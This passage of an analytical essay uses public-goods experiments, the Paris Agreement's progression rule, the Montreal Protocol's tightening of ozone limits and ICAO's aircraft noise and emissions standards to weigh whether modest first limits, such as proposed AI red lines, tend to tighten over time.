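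This experiment used the same game as the one in Magdeburg. A binding minimum raised average cooperation to 49.3 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent under the ratchet rule alone. Cooperation was also about 11 percentage points higher than with no rule, though that difference was only marginally significant. The voluntary minimum did not significantly improve cooperation over the ratchet rule alone.

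The binding minimum works because proposing a high figure is safe. The lowest proposal becomes the minimum, so a player who proposes a high figure has to contribute that much only if everyone else proposes at least as much. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also want to begin with the lowest common denominator, and this experiment suggests that such a start need not be weak. But all four players had the same interests, so each had reason to propose the level that was best for the group. States have different interests. In the earlier example of ten states that preferred depths from 1 to 10, state 1 would propose a depth of 1, and the other nine would get a shallow agreement. Alt and colleagues also find it hard to imagine sovereign states accepting an enforceable minimum.

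The results bear on the critics' complaint that a limit makes everything short of it acceptable. At the start of each game, groups with a binding minimum set it at 32 per cent on average but contributed 44 per cent, so many participants gave well beyond what the rule required. Gallier and Sturm note that earlier experiments also found that compulsory minimums usually did not displace all voluntary giving. With a voluntary minimum, the average suggestion was 21 per cent and the average contribution 24 per cent. The suggestion might have acted as an anchor or a focal point, but the groups chose it themselves, and cautious people would suggest little and give little even if the suggestion had no influence on them.

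The voluntary minimum did about as well as the binding one in the first game, but it became less effective with repeated use. Each member who fell short lowered the minimum that the group chose for the next game by about 8 points, and the others also gave less on top of it. Participants who had complied at the start reacted most strongly. By the fifth game, groups were contributing 9 points less than their own suggested minimum. This gives some support to the complaint that each ignored AI red line weakens the next, although the suggestion here concerned an amount of money and the people who ignored it faced no blame outside the group.

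Alt and colleagues give weaker confirmation of the harm from ratchet rules than their headline figures suggest. Their comparison between the ratchet rule and no rule combined new online sessions with most of the Magdeburg groups. In the new sessions alone, the groups with the rule again did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the Cologne result included, there is strong evidence that ratchet rules lower the first contribution, but the evidence that they lower the total comes mainly from one experiment.

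### Requirements that rise on a schedule

Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher report a more favourable result for gradual tightening in *One Step at a Time* (2020). Participants played a game in which each group member paid either a required amount or nothing. If everyone paid, they all got their money back with a bonus. If anyone refused, those who had paid lost their contribution. The required amount started low and rose slowly in some groups, and was high from the beginning in others. According to Gallier and Sturm's summary, the groups with gradual increases were especially successful.

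Two features explain much of the contrast with Magdeburg. The experimenters raised the requirement whatever the participants had done, so contributing generously did not increase what participants had to contribute later, and nobody had a reason to hold back. Participants also could not profit from other people's contributions without making their own. They needed only enough confidence that everyone else would contribute, and succeeding with small amounts could give them that confidence.

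A limit on technology could resemble either game. If ten laboratories would each prefer to forgo a dangerous experiment as long as the other nine did too, their problem is a lack of confidence in one another, and easy first steps should help. If one of them would gain by running the experiment while the others refrained, it would still be tempted to do so after any number of easy steps.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, ran an experiment designed around climate agreements. Starting with an easier form of cooperation did not build greater trust or improve cooperation later. This is evidence against the idea that a modest first treaty will by itself create the trust needed for a demanding one.

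### What targets and reviews change

Many agreements rely on publicity instead of a binding rule. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students play a game in groups of five, in which they could contribute chips to reduce the risk of a disaster. Each student had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the probability of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100.

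The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another on the German school scale, before contributing, halfway through or afterwards.

In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew that grading would come at the end. They were then 19 per cent higher than without a review, which cut the probability of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent, but even this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that reviews did harm.

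Their figures also suggest how a first number influences later ones. Individual pledges were 0.21 chips higher for each extra chip in the group's target. The target had no clear direct effect on contributions. Expectations mattered more: for each extra chip a student expected the others to give on average, she gave about three-quarters of a chip more. The target looks more like a focal point than an anchor, because it worked through what people thought others would do. But the groups chose their own targets, so ambitious students may have set high ones and would have pledged more anyway.

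### The Paris Agreement's progression rule

The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains a ratchet rule similar to the strict version in Magdeburg. Governments set their own climate pledges, called nationally determined contributions, and renew them every five years. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current" one. Governments also take stock of their collective progress every five years.

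The first Paris pledges fell well short of what would keep warming below 2°C, which is consistent with the Magdeburg results. But the pledges that followed the 2009 Copenhagen conference, years before governments adopted the Paris progression rule, had also fallen far short. Low first pledges could therefore reflect governments holding back because of the rule, or just the usual temptation to leave the work to others. Nobody can observe what the same governments would have pledged in 2015 without the rule.

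When governments updated their pledges for the Glasgow conference in 2021, more than half of the updates did not meet the progression requirement, according to Alt and colleagues, who cite the UN Environment Programme. That could not have happened in the laboratory, where the software refused any contribution below the minimum. The obvious failure in 2021 was therefore non-compliance rather than holding back. Governments that expect to be able to ignore a ratchet rule have little reason to start low because of it. They can also leave the treaty, as President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would do. The treaty allowed the withdrawal to take effect from November 2020.

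In this respect the Paris rule looks more like the voluntary minimum that Alt and colleagues tested, under which people who had complied began to do less when others fell short. It is harder to tell whether governments react this way, because a government that weakens its plans after a neighbour misses a target may also have had an election or an energy crisis.

Gallier and colleagues infer from the Cologne results that climate negotiators should meet and revise their commitments more often. This depends on how quickly countries can see what others have done. Participants in Cologne were dividing up actual money and could respond within minutes. The first Paris pledges ran to 2025 or 2030, so governments had to make their second pledges before anyone could know whether the first had been kept. If countries pledged every year, they would have more promises to react to but not necessarily more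 evidence of what others had done.

### From students to states and industries

Payments in the Magdeburg experiment averaged €9.50 for about an hour. Small stakes need not invalidate a result, and experimenters have seen the willingness to cooperate conditionally in many settings, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to how governments would behave. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. Gallier and Sturm also note that their participants, unlike governments, were identical, could not talk, did not choose the rule and could not leave the game. People often behave differently under rules they have chosen, and diplomats talk for years. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, came somewhat closer to diplomacy by simulating international talks to compare one common commitment with separate national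 ones.

For limits on technology, a larger omission is that the cost of contributing never fell in these games. Players could not invent a cleaner process, discover that a feared cost was small, or sell a substitute to the others. If a first limit prompts engineers to find a cheaper method, a later limit can be stricter without anyone becoming more generous, and a ratchet rule could then work much better than it did in Magdeburg. Firms can also respond by holding back improvements. Amano and Ohashi (2018), whom Gallier and Sturm cite, concluded from sales data that Japanese television makers did this with energy efficiency when the best current product set the future standard.

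The games also let participants vary their contributions in small units, while a red line is a prohibition that a state either accepts or rejects. A cautious participant in Magdeburg could start with 20 tokens instead of 50, but a cautious government facing an irreversible ban on some use of AI might refuse to sign, or might insist on a definition so narrow that the ban would not constrain it.

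## How the Montreal Protocol's limits were tightened

The cost of contributing fell quickly in the ozone negotiations, unlike in the laboratory games, where it never fell. Within nine years, governments had turned a modest first limit into a ban for rich countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put into refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams.

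### From a half cut to a ban

The 1987 text covered eight chemicals: five CFCs (numbers 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402), which were used in fire extinguishers. Each country had to hold its yearly consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and similar but slightly looser caps applied to production. Countries only had to hold halons at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could delay the limits by ten years.

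The parties then replaced this schedule twice in five years. The dates below are those for developed countries.

| Meeting | CFC consumption allowed, as a share of 1986 | Halon consumption allowed, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
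| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

The current text also sets a cap of 150 per cent for July 1991 to December 1992. That period lasted eighteen months, so the cap did not loosen the yearly limit, which stayed at 100 per cent while the parties moved to calendar years.

Under the Montreal schedule, a country that consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986 could have consumed 1,125 units from 1990 through 2005. The Copenhagen schedule reduced this to 450 units, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

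The London agreement is some evidence against the view that a first number anchors later ones. Before 1987 the United States had wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent and the European Community little more than a cap on production, so the 50 per cent cut was a compromise. If it had been a strong anchor, delegates in London might have negotiated over cuts of 60 or 70 per cent, but they agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000. A complete phase-out is an obvious target to settle on, however, and nobody knows whether the delegates would have chosen an earlier date if they had started without the 1987 schedule.

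The list of chemicals grew as well. The London amendment added twelve, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Copenhagen amendment added the pesticide methyl bromide and two large families of chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to the ozone layer. A 1999 amendment added one more, bringing the total to 96 ozone-depleting substances.

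In 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the protocol to 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to deal with a side effect of its earlier limits. Industry had adopted HFCs to replace CFCs and HCFCs. They do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045, and a smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, by 85 per cent by 2047. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

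### Adjustments and amendments

Article 6 requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, based on reports from expert panels. The three panels cover the science of the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Hundreds of experts contribute to the science panel's report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The timetable NOAA published for the 2026 edition scheduled outside review for April, agreement on the executive summary in Geneva for July, and delivery of the full report for 31 December.

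The parties can then act in two ways. The first is an adjustment, which is a stricter schedule for a chemical that the treaty already controls. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, a UN office, sends out formal notice.

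If 150 developing and 48 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 132 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 25 from developed ones. No single country can block it, but half of either group can. The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users more weight. The parties changed the rule in 1990, when they wanted China and India to join.

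Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. When countries ratified the Protocol, they agreed in advance only to changes in the schedule for listed chemicals, so those changes need no further consent. Ten years after the Kigali meeting, Iran had still not ratified the amendment adopted there, and its officials blamed the latest delay on US and Israeli attacks, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

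The parties can also use an adjustment to relax a rule. In 2018 they added old fire-fighting equipment and the manufacture of rocket engines to the list of uses for which developed countries may consume a small remaining quantity of HCFCs after 2020.

### One decision, from panel to binding schedule

The 2007 decision on HCFCs is an example of this procedure. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, 1995) had required developing countries only to freeze HCFC consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level and to end it by 2040. This gave them a reason to consume more HCFCs, because every extra tonne consumed in 2015 would raise their allowance for the next 24 years. The CFC schedule had avoided this problem by using 1986 as its baseline, a year that was already over when governments signed.

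In 2006 the science panel's assessment listed an earlier end to HCFCs as one of the remaining ways to speed up ozone recovery, and the parties asked the technology panel to study the benefits. Nine countries had submitted six proposals by March 2007, just inside the six-month deadline. A working group of all the parties discussed them in June, and a task force of the technology panel reported in August.

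In September the parties met in Montreal and agreed that developing countries would freeze consumption in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, cut it in steps from 2015, and end it in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. In the same package they promised developing countries stable and sufficient funding for the agreed extra costs. The schedule bound every party from May 2008, fourteen months after the proposals, and no parliament had to approve it. The new baseline period was still two years away, so the incentive to expand production lasted a little longer.

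Funding is decided through a similar process. In July 2026 a working group in Bangkok considered the technology panel's first estimate of the funding developing countries would need for 2027–2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The group asked for further analysis, which the panel was to provide in a supplementary report, according to notes that UNEP (2026), the UN's environment programme, prepared for the November meeting where the funding would be decided.

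### The state of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The atmosphere responds slowly because these chemicals last for decades in the air. Their level above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone hole is a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each southern spring.

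The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment has been published, and NOAA says the full report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026, American researchers estimated that the ozone hole would recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

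The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because it also depends on the weather. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that isolates cold Antarctic air. The same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

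### Where the tightening fell short

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and substitutes were less convenient. In 1995 the parties agreed to end its use in developed countries by 2010. In 1997 they moved the date to 2005, with cuts of 25, 50 and 70 per cent before then. But the same decision broadened the exemption for uses that could continue after the end date, from "critical agricultural uses" to any "critical uses". Fumigation for quarantine and before shipment stayed outside the limit.

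The limit fell to zero in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions worth about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, although some of this had to come from stocks. The cap for the previous two years had been 30 per cent, so American farmers could use about as much as before. The exemptions then shrank each year, and the United States had none by 2017, which delayed the full ban by roughly a decade.

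Conduct on CFC-11 loosened although the treaty's text did not change. Production for most uses should have ended everywhere by 2010, but *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019) recalled that in 2018 scientists revealed an unexpected rise in emissions after 2012. Researchers found the increase because the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have, and they traced much of it to eastern China. No government had reported the production, and countries' own reports could not have exposed it, because the treaty relies on each government to count what its factories make. Emissions then dropped again.

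Similar disputes continue. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, describes discrepancies between atmospheric monitoring and reported emissions as one of the more contentious items at the parties' meeting in November 2025. A year later, KT Press reported the same kind of discrepancy for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making an HCFC.

A larger gap lies in the definition of production, which excludes feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock would leak and that its use would decline. But its use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western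 and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, estimates that leaks at current rates will delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). The parties repeatedly tightened the limits on listed uses but left this exclusion unchanged, although they could have used the same panels and meetings to address it.

Several countries openly resisted adding HFCs to the protocol, and agreement took seven years. Island states first proposed the change in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a proposal of their own. India, China, the Gulf states and others argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties because they did not harm ozone, and they worried about the cost of substitutes. For several years they prevented even the start of formal negotiations. Supporters could in principle have put an amendment to a two-thirds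 vote, but nobody forced one, because the parties had always decided such matters by consensus and the objectors could have declined to ratify.

### Why the limits tightened

Five explanations compete, and all five factors were present for most of the period.

The adjustment procedure let governments change the limits quickly once they wanted to. In London in 1990, the same delegates adopted an adjustment for the original chemicals and an amendment for the new ones. The adjustment bound every party by March 1991, while the amendment took effect only in August 1992, and only for parties that had ratified it. Because the meeting and the science were the same, the seventeen-month gap is mostly due to the procedure. But every country eventually ratified the London amendment, so the procedure affected how quickly the limits were tightened more than how far. The procedure also can't explain why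 the parties acted in 1990 and 1992 in particular, since it was in force from the beginning.

New scientific findings fit the timing of the tightening better. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, but nobody had established its cause when the protocol was negotiated in 1987, and the negotiators did not take it into account. Weeks after they signed, measurements from aircraft over Antarctica pointed to chlorine from CFCs as the cause. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

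DuPont's response suggests that the evidence mattered. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and early that month its chairman told American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Three weeks later, after the panel reported, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The cost of substitutes is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the decision.

Over a longer period, substitutes and profits did matter. DuPont stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it looked likely again. The company could expect to sell the replacements at higher prices, and a worldwide ban would stop competitors from undercutting them with CFCs. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards without CFC-113, sometimes for less money. These developments support the case for weak first limits if the 1987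 cap prompted the search for substitutes, but less so if firms were responding to the prospect of strict national laws, which might have come sooner without the treaty.

Article 4 restricts trade with countries outside the treaty in the controlled chemicals and some products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more as others joined. This helps explain why nearly every country joined, and why governments could tighten the limits without fearing that production would move abroad. But the trade rules, like the procedure, dated from 1987, so they cannot explain when the parties acted.

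The parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within about two years. The fund does not explain why rich countries sped up their own cuts, for which they received nothing, but it was probably necessary for the HCFC decision of 2007. The parties provided $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, but in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). If developing countries keep to their HFC schedules despite the reduced funding, that will be some evidence that the fund mattered less than its supporters think.

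### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The European Community and the United States both set deadlines for ending CFCs before the treaty did. The Community resolved in March 1989 to end them by 2000, fifteen months before the London meeting adopted that date. In February 1992 President Bush announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995, nine months before the Copenhagen meeting set the same deadline for all developed countries. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the new schedules were shallow for these leaders, who had already decided to go as far, and deeper for countries that had made no such plans. But the leaders may have moved partly because they expected the treaty to hold their competitors to the same limits, so the dates alone don't show how much the treaty influenced the leaders' decisions.

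Company records would help more, because they could show when firms' own estimates of the cost of replacing CFCs fell. If the estimates fell before each meeting, cheaper substitutes probably made the stricter limits possible. If they fell mainly afterwards, governments tightened the limits first and industry adapted.

Comparing chemicals covered by the same treaty holds many of its rules constant. Methyl bromide came under the same adjustment procedure, trade rules and panels as CFCs, and scientists had established that it damaged ozone. Its phase-out was slower in practice, and the most obvious difference is that farmers lacked good substitutes and had political influence. HFCs had no link to the ozone hole and limiting them required an amendment, so either the science or the procedure could explain their long delay. If an adjustment failed despite strong science and cheap substitutes, that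 would be evidence against the procedural explanation. A quick amendment on a problem that was expensive to fix would suggest that ratification is a smaller obstacle than it appears.

The Protocol's record shows that a weak first limit does not always hold conduct at its first level. But so many favourable conditions were present at once that the record cannot show which of them a new agreement could do without. The phase-outs of CFCs, halons and HCFCs are also not three independent successes, because the same officials and panels worked on all of them, and governments that had seen industry give up CFCs at tolerable cost had reason to expect that it could give up HCFCs too.

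## Aircraft standards that follow available technology

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has repeatedly tightened its environmental limits, as the Montreal parties did, but many of its stricter limits have required little of manufacturers. ICAO mostly sets technology-following standards, which existing technology already meets. A technology-forcing standard requires more than products on the market can deliver when governments adopt it.

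### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO's 193 member states elect 36 states to its Council. The Council's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), founded in 1983, prepares the limits in cycles of about three years and finished its thirteenth in February 2025. CAEP has to consider whether a limit is technically feasible, economically reasonable and good for the environment, and whether controlling one problem would make another worse.

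ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) describes how CAEP defined feasibility for its latest limits on noise and carbon dioxide (CO2). A technology counted only if tests were likely to have proved it on a complete, flight-qualified system by 2029 and it would suit a sufficient range of new aeroplanes. CAEP used the same cut-off for a limit that starts in 2035, so it excluded technology likely to be proved only in the six years between.

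Manufacturers told CAEP how far each model could improve and supplied the CO2 figures for 115 of the 156 aeroplanes in the database. They have a reason to understate possible improvements, because a low forecast supports a lenient limit. The CO2 improvements they reported for the new-design options averaged 3.6 per cent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this figure is too low, since some of the data are confidential.

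CAEP's recommendation goes to the Council, which needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, to adopt it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that the new standard then binds all members unless a majority of them register disapproval. Shipping treaties use a similar procedure, called tacit acceptance. At least 97 states would have to object, so no single government can block a change. But a state whose own rules differ from the standard can keep them by notifying ICAO of the difference, an exception that adjustments under the Montreal Protocol do not allow.

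### Noise limits since the 1970s

Authorities measure an aircraft's noise at three points: beside the runway during take-off, under the climb, and under the approach to landing. Each point has its own limit, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The cumulative margin is the total number of decibels by which the aircraft is below the three limits. An aircraft that is 5 decibels below one limit, 7 below another and 3 below the third has a cumulative margin of 15 decibels.

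The successive noise standards are named after chapters of an annex to ICAO's founding treaty. Since 2006, ICAO has expressed each one as a cumulative margin below the Chapter 3 limits, as Rutherford (2025) explains in *The International Civil Aviation Organization’s CAEP/13 aircraft noise standards*.

| Standard | Period or start date for new designs | Cumulative margin required below Chapter 3, in decibels |
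|---|---|---|
| Chapter 2 | Before October 1977 | None (the original limits) |
| Chapter 3 | October 1977 | 0 |
| Chapter 4 | January 2006 | 10 |
| Chapter 14 | 2017, or 2020 for aircraft under 55 tonnes | 17 |
| Chapter 16 | January 2029 | 23 for larger aircraft, 19 for smaller ones |

The aircraft with a margin of 15 decibels would meet Chapter 4 but not Chapter 14. These totals make the reduction in noise look larger than it sounds. A cumulative margin of 23 decibels averages less than 8 at each measuring point, and people hear a drop of 10 decibels as roughly a halving of loudness. A large new aircraft that only just meets the rules in 2029 will therefore sound somewhat more than half as loud as one that only just met them in 1977.

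Many current designs are already 10 to 15 decibels below the Chapter 14 noise limit. Chapter 16 lowers the limit by a further 6 decibels, so those designs meet it with 4 to 9 decibels to spare, years before it takes effect. Rutherford expects the major manufacturers to need no substantive design changes. The European Commission supported the new standards but conceded that some of them might not require radical design changes or new technology.

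Noise limits that barely constrained new designs had more effect when governments applied them to aircraft already in service. The United States phased out jets that predated the noise rules in 1985 and restricted Chapter 2 aircraft in 2000. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore restricted them in 2002. Some airports also charge louder aircraft more to land, based on their certified noise levels.

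### Nitrogen oxides and the pressure allowance

Nitrogen oxides form when air gets very hot inside an engine, and they pollute the air around airports. ICAO limits how many grams of them an engine may emit per kilonewton of thrust over a standard landing and take-off. The limit is looser for engines with a higher pressure ratio, which compress the air more before burning fuel in it. High compression saves fuel but tends to produce more nitrogen oxides. The table gives the limits for large engines at two pressure ratios.

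| Start of limit | Grams per kilonewton at a pressure ratio of 30 | At a pressure ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100 | 130 |
| 1996 | 80 | 104 |
| 2004 | 67 | 97 |
| 2008 | 59 | 89 |
| 2014 | 50 | 80 |

For an engine with a pressure ratio of 30, the limit has halved. But manufacturers have raised pressure ratios to save fuel, and engines with higher ratios are allowed to emit more. The 1996 limit allowed 80 grams for an engine with a ratio of 30, and the 2014 limit allows the same amount for an engine with a ratio of 45. For a manufacturer that moved from 30 to 45, four rounds of rules lowered the limit only from 100 grams to 80.

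These limits first apply to new engine types. ICAO has later used a limit as a production cut-off, which stops manufacturers from building older engine types that fail it. The 2008 limit became a production cut-off at the end of 2012.

Limits on different pollutants can also conflict. ICAO modelled one CO2 limit that would have raised aviation's nitrogen oxide emissions in 2050 by 4.7 per cent, because some aeroplanes with cleaner-burning engines would have gone out of production.

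### The carbon dioxide limits

ICAO's Assembly asked for a CO2 standard in 2010, CAEP spent six years developing one, and the Council adopted it in March 2017. The standard limits the fuel an aircraft burns per kilometre in cruise, adjusted for cabin size, and allows heavier aircraft to burn more. According to ICAO's *Climate Change Technology Standards*, it applied to new designs from 2020 and to certain modified designs from 2023. From 2028, manufacturers cannot build any model that exceeds the production limit, which is about 4 per cent looser than the limit for new designs.

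Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, compared this production limit with the aircraft being delivered to airlines. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that campaigns for stricter standards. The average new jet was 6 per cent better than the 2028 limit by 2019 at the latest, and 8 per cent better in 2024. About 5 per cent of the passenger jets delivered in 2024 did not meet the limit. Freighters did worse, and a Boeing 767 freighter delivered that year exceeded the limit by 14 per cent. These figures are mostly computer estimates, because only one aircraft, the Airbus A330-900, had been certified to the standard.

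In February 2025 CAEP recommended stricter CO2 limits along with the Chapter 16 noise standard, and the Council adopted both on 27 March 2026. New designs of large aeroplanes must meet a CO2 limit 10 per cent stricter from the end of 2031, and small ones a limit 3 per cent stricter. The production limit changes in 2035, as ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards* details:

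- Aeroplanes under 46 tonnes keep the 2028 production limit.
- Those between 70 and 115 tonnes, which include most single-aisle airliners, must meet the 2017 limit for new designs.
- Those above 150 tonnes must beat that limit by 2 per cent.

The production limit therefore tightens by roughly 4 per cent for single-aisle airliners and 6 per cent for the heaviest aircraft. The average jet in 2024 was 8 per cent below the old limit, so it would have met the new one eleven years before it takes effect.

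The Council set 3 August 2026 as the effective date for the amendments and 1 January 2027 as the date from which states should apply them. The stricter limits begin only in 2029, 2031 and 2035.

### Tightening on paper and in the factory

ICAO estimated how many of 92 aeroplane models could stay in production under different limits for 2035. Under the two options closest to the one it adopted, 98 per cent of the models could, including every single-aisle and wide-body airliner, though a few would need modifications.

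Under a much stricter option, more than half the single-aisle and wide-body models would have gone out of production. Total costs up to 2050 would have fallen by $167 billion, compared with $14 billion to $17 billion under the mild options. Part of that saving arose because the simulation replaced the discontinued aeroplanes with others of different sizes and prices, which also changed the number of flights, so the figure doesn't prove that CAEP turned down a better-value standard. Even the option that saved the most fuel would have cut consumption in 2050 by only 2 per cent.

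The limit for new designs looks more demanding. The Council made it 10 per cent stricter than the 2017 limit, when only about 60 per cent of current and announced models could meet a limit 9 per cent stricter, even after modification. But manufacturers may keep building existing models that fail it, and new versions of those models are also exempt. The Airbus A321XLR, a long-range version of the A321, beats the 2028 production limit by only 3 per cent and would have failed the limit for new designs that began in 2020, which did not apply to it.

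Manufacturers can also avoid the limit for new designs by not introducing any. They introduced 32 new types in the late 1990s but only four between 2020 and 2024. Neither Boeing nor Airbus plans a new single-aisle aircraft before the mid-2030s. At the start of 2025, five years after the first CO2 limit for new designs took effect, no aircraft had been certified to it.

When a new design does appear, ordinary progress will probably be enough for it to pass. Each generation of aircraft has typically burned about 15 per cent less fuel than the one it replaced. A design that improved on the 2024 average by that much would be about 22 per cent better than the 2028 production limit, and the 2031 limit for large new designs is only about 14 per cent stricter than the production limit.

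If a manufacturer could not meet a much stricter limit for new designs with available technology, it might cancel the new aircraft and go on selling the old one. Hameed and Rutherford therefore put more weight on the production limit. They suggest making it about 15 per cent stricter from 2032 and letting manufacturers offset their worse models with better ones.

### The case for a limit that most aircraft already meet

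ICAO defends its standards as a way to ensure that new aircraft use the latest technology, under rules that suit regulators and manufacturers in every region. Tony Tyler, head of the airlines' trade association IATA, made a similar case in 2013. He argued that global standards take account of what states can do and give airlines certainty when they invest in fleets (*IATA applauds ICAO-CAEP agreement on a more stringent noise standard for aircraft*, International Airport Review, 2013).

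A limit that follows technology can also stop manufacturers from going back to older designs. If fuel became very cheap, an airline might prefer an inexpensive, inefficient aircraft, and the production limit would prevent anyone from building it. Five per cent of passenger jets failed the limit in 2024, which suggests that this protection has some value even at present fuel prices.

Supersonic aircraft provide a stronger example. From 2029, new supersonic designs must meet the Chapter 14 noise limits, which ordinary jets meet easily. The United States had proposed looser limits for some of them several years earlier. Rutherford expects that meeting Chapter 14 will require novel engines and could raise fuel burn by up to 40 per cent compared with meeting Chapter 3. A limit based on existing technology for ordinary jets can therefore require new technology for supersonic aircraft.

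The argument about keeping every state in the agreement is harder to assess. A government could file a difference if a strict limit threatened its factories, and manufacturers might then face conflicting rules in different markets. But Boeing and Airbus have built 78 per cent of all commercial jets since 1960. If the United States and the European Union agreed on a strict production limit, it would cover most new aircraft even if many other states opted out.

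### What the fuel-burn record can show about cause

New jets in 2024 burned about 43 per cent less fuel to carry a tonne one kilometre than new jets did in 1970. Nearly all of that improvement came before any CO2 limit applied. Anticipation of the limit can't explain much of it either, since Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 and Airbus the A350 in 2006, years before ICAO's Assembly asked for a standard.

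Airlines pay for their fuel, so they have their own reason to want efficient aircraft. But fuel prices don't fully explain the record of efficiency gains. The ICCT found in an earlier analysis that efficiency improved substantially in only two of the five decades from 1960 to 2010.

Progress almost stopped after 2020, the year the first CO2 limit began. Certifying a new aircraft takes four or five years and designing one takes longer, so the shortage of new types in the early 2020s reflects decisions that manufacturers mostly made before the limit applied, and some of them before the Council adopted it. This timing makes it unlikely that an easy limit made manufacturers complacent, as critics of red lines might argue. The pandemic also changed the mix of aircraft that airlines bought.

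The aircraft in Hameed and Rutherford's data range from 25 per cent better than the 2028 limit to well over it. If manufacturers had been designing to the limit, their models should have clustered just inside it. The spread suggests that the limit neither drove the improvement nor held it back.

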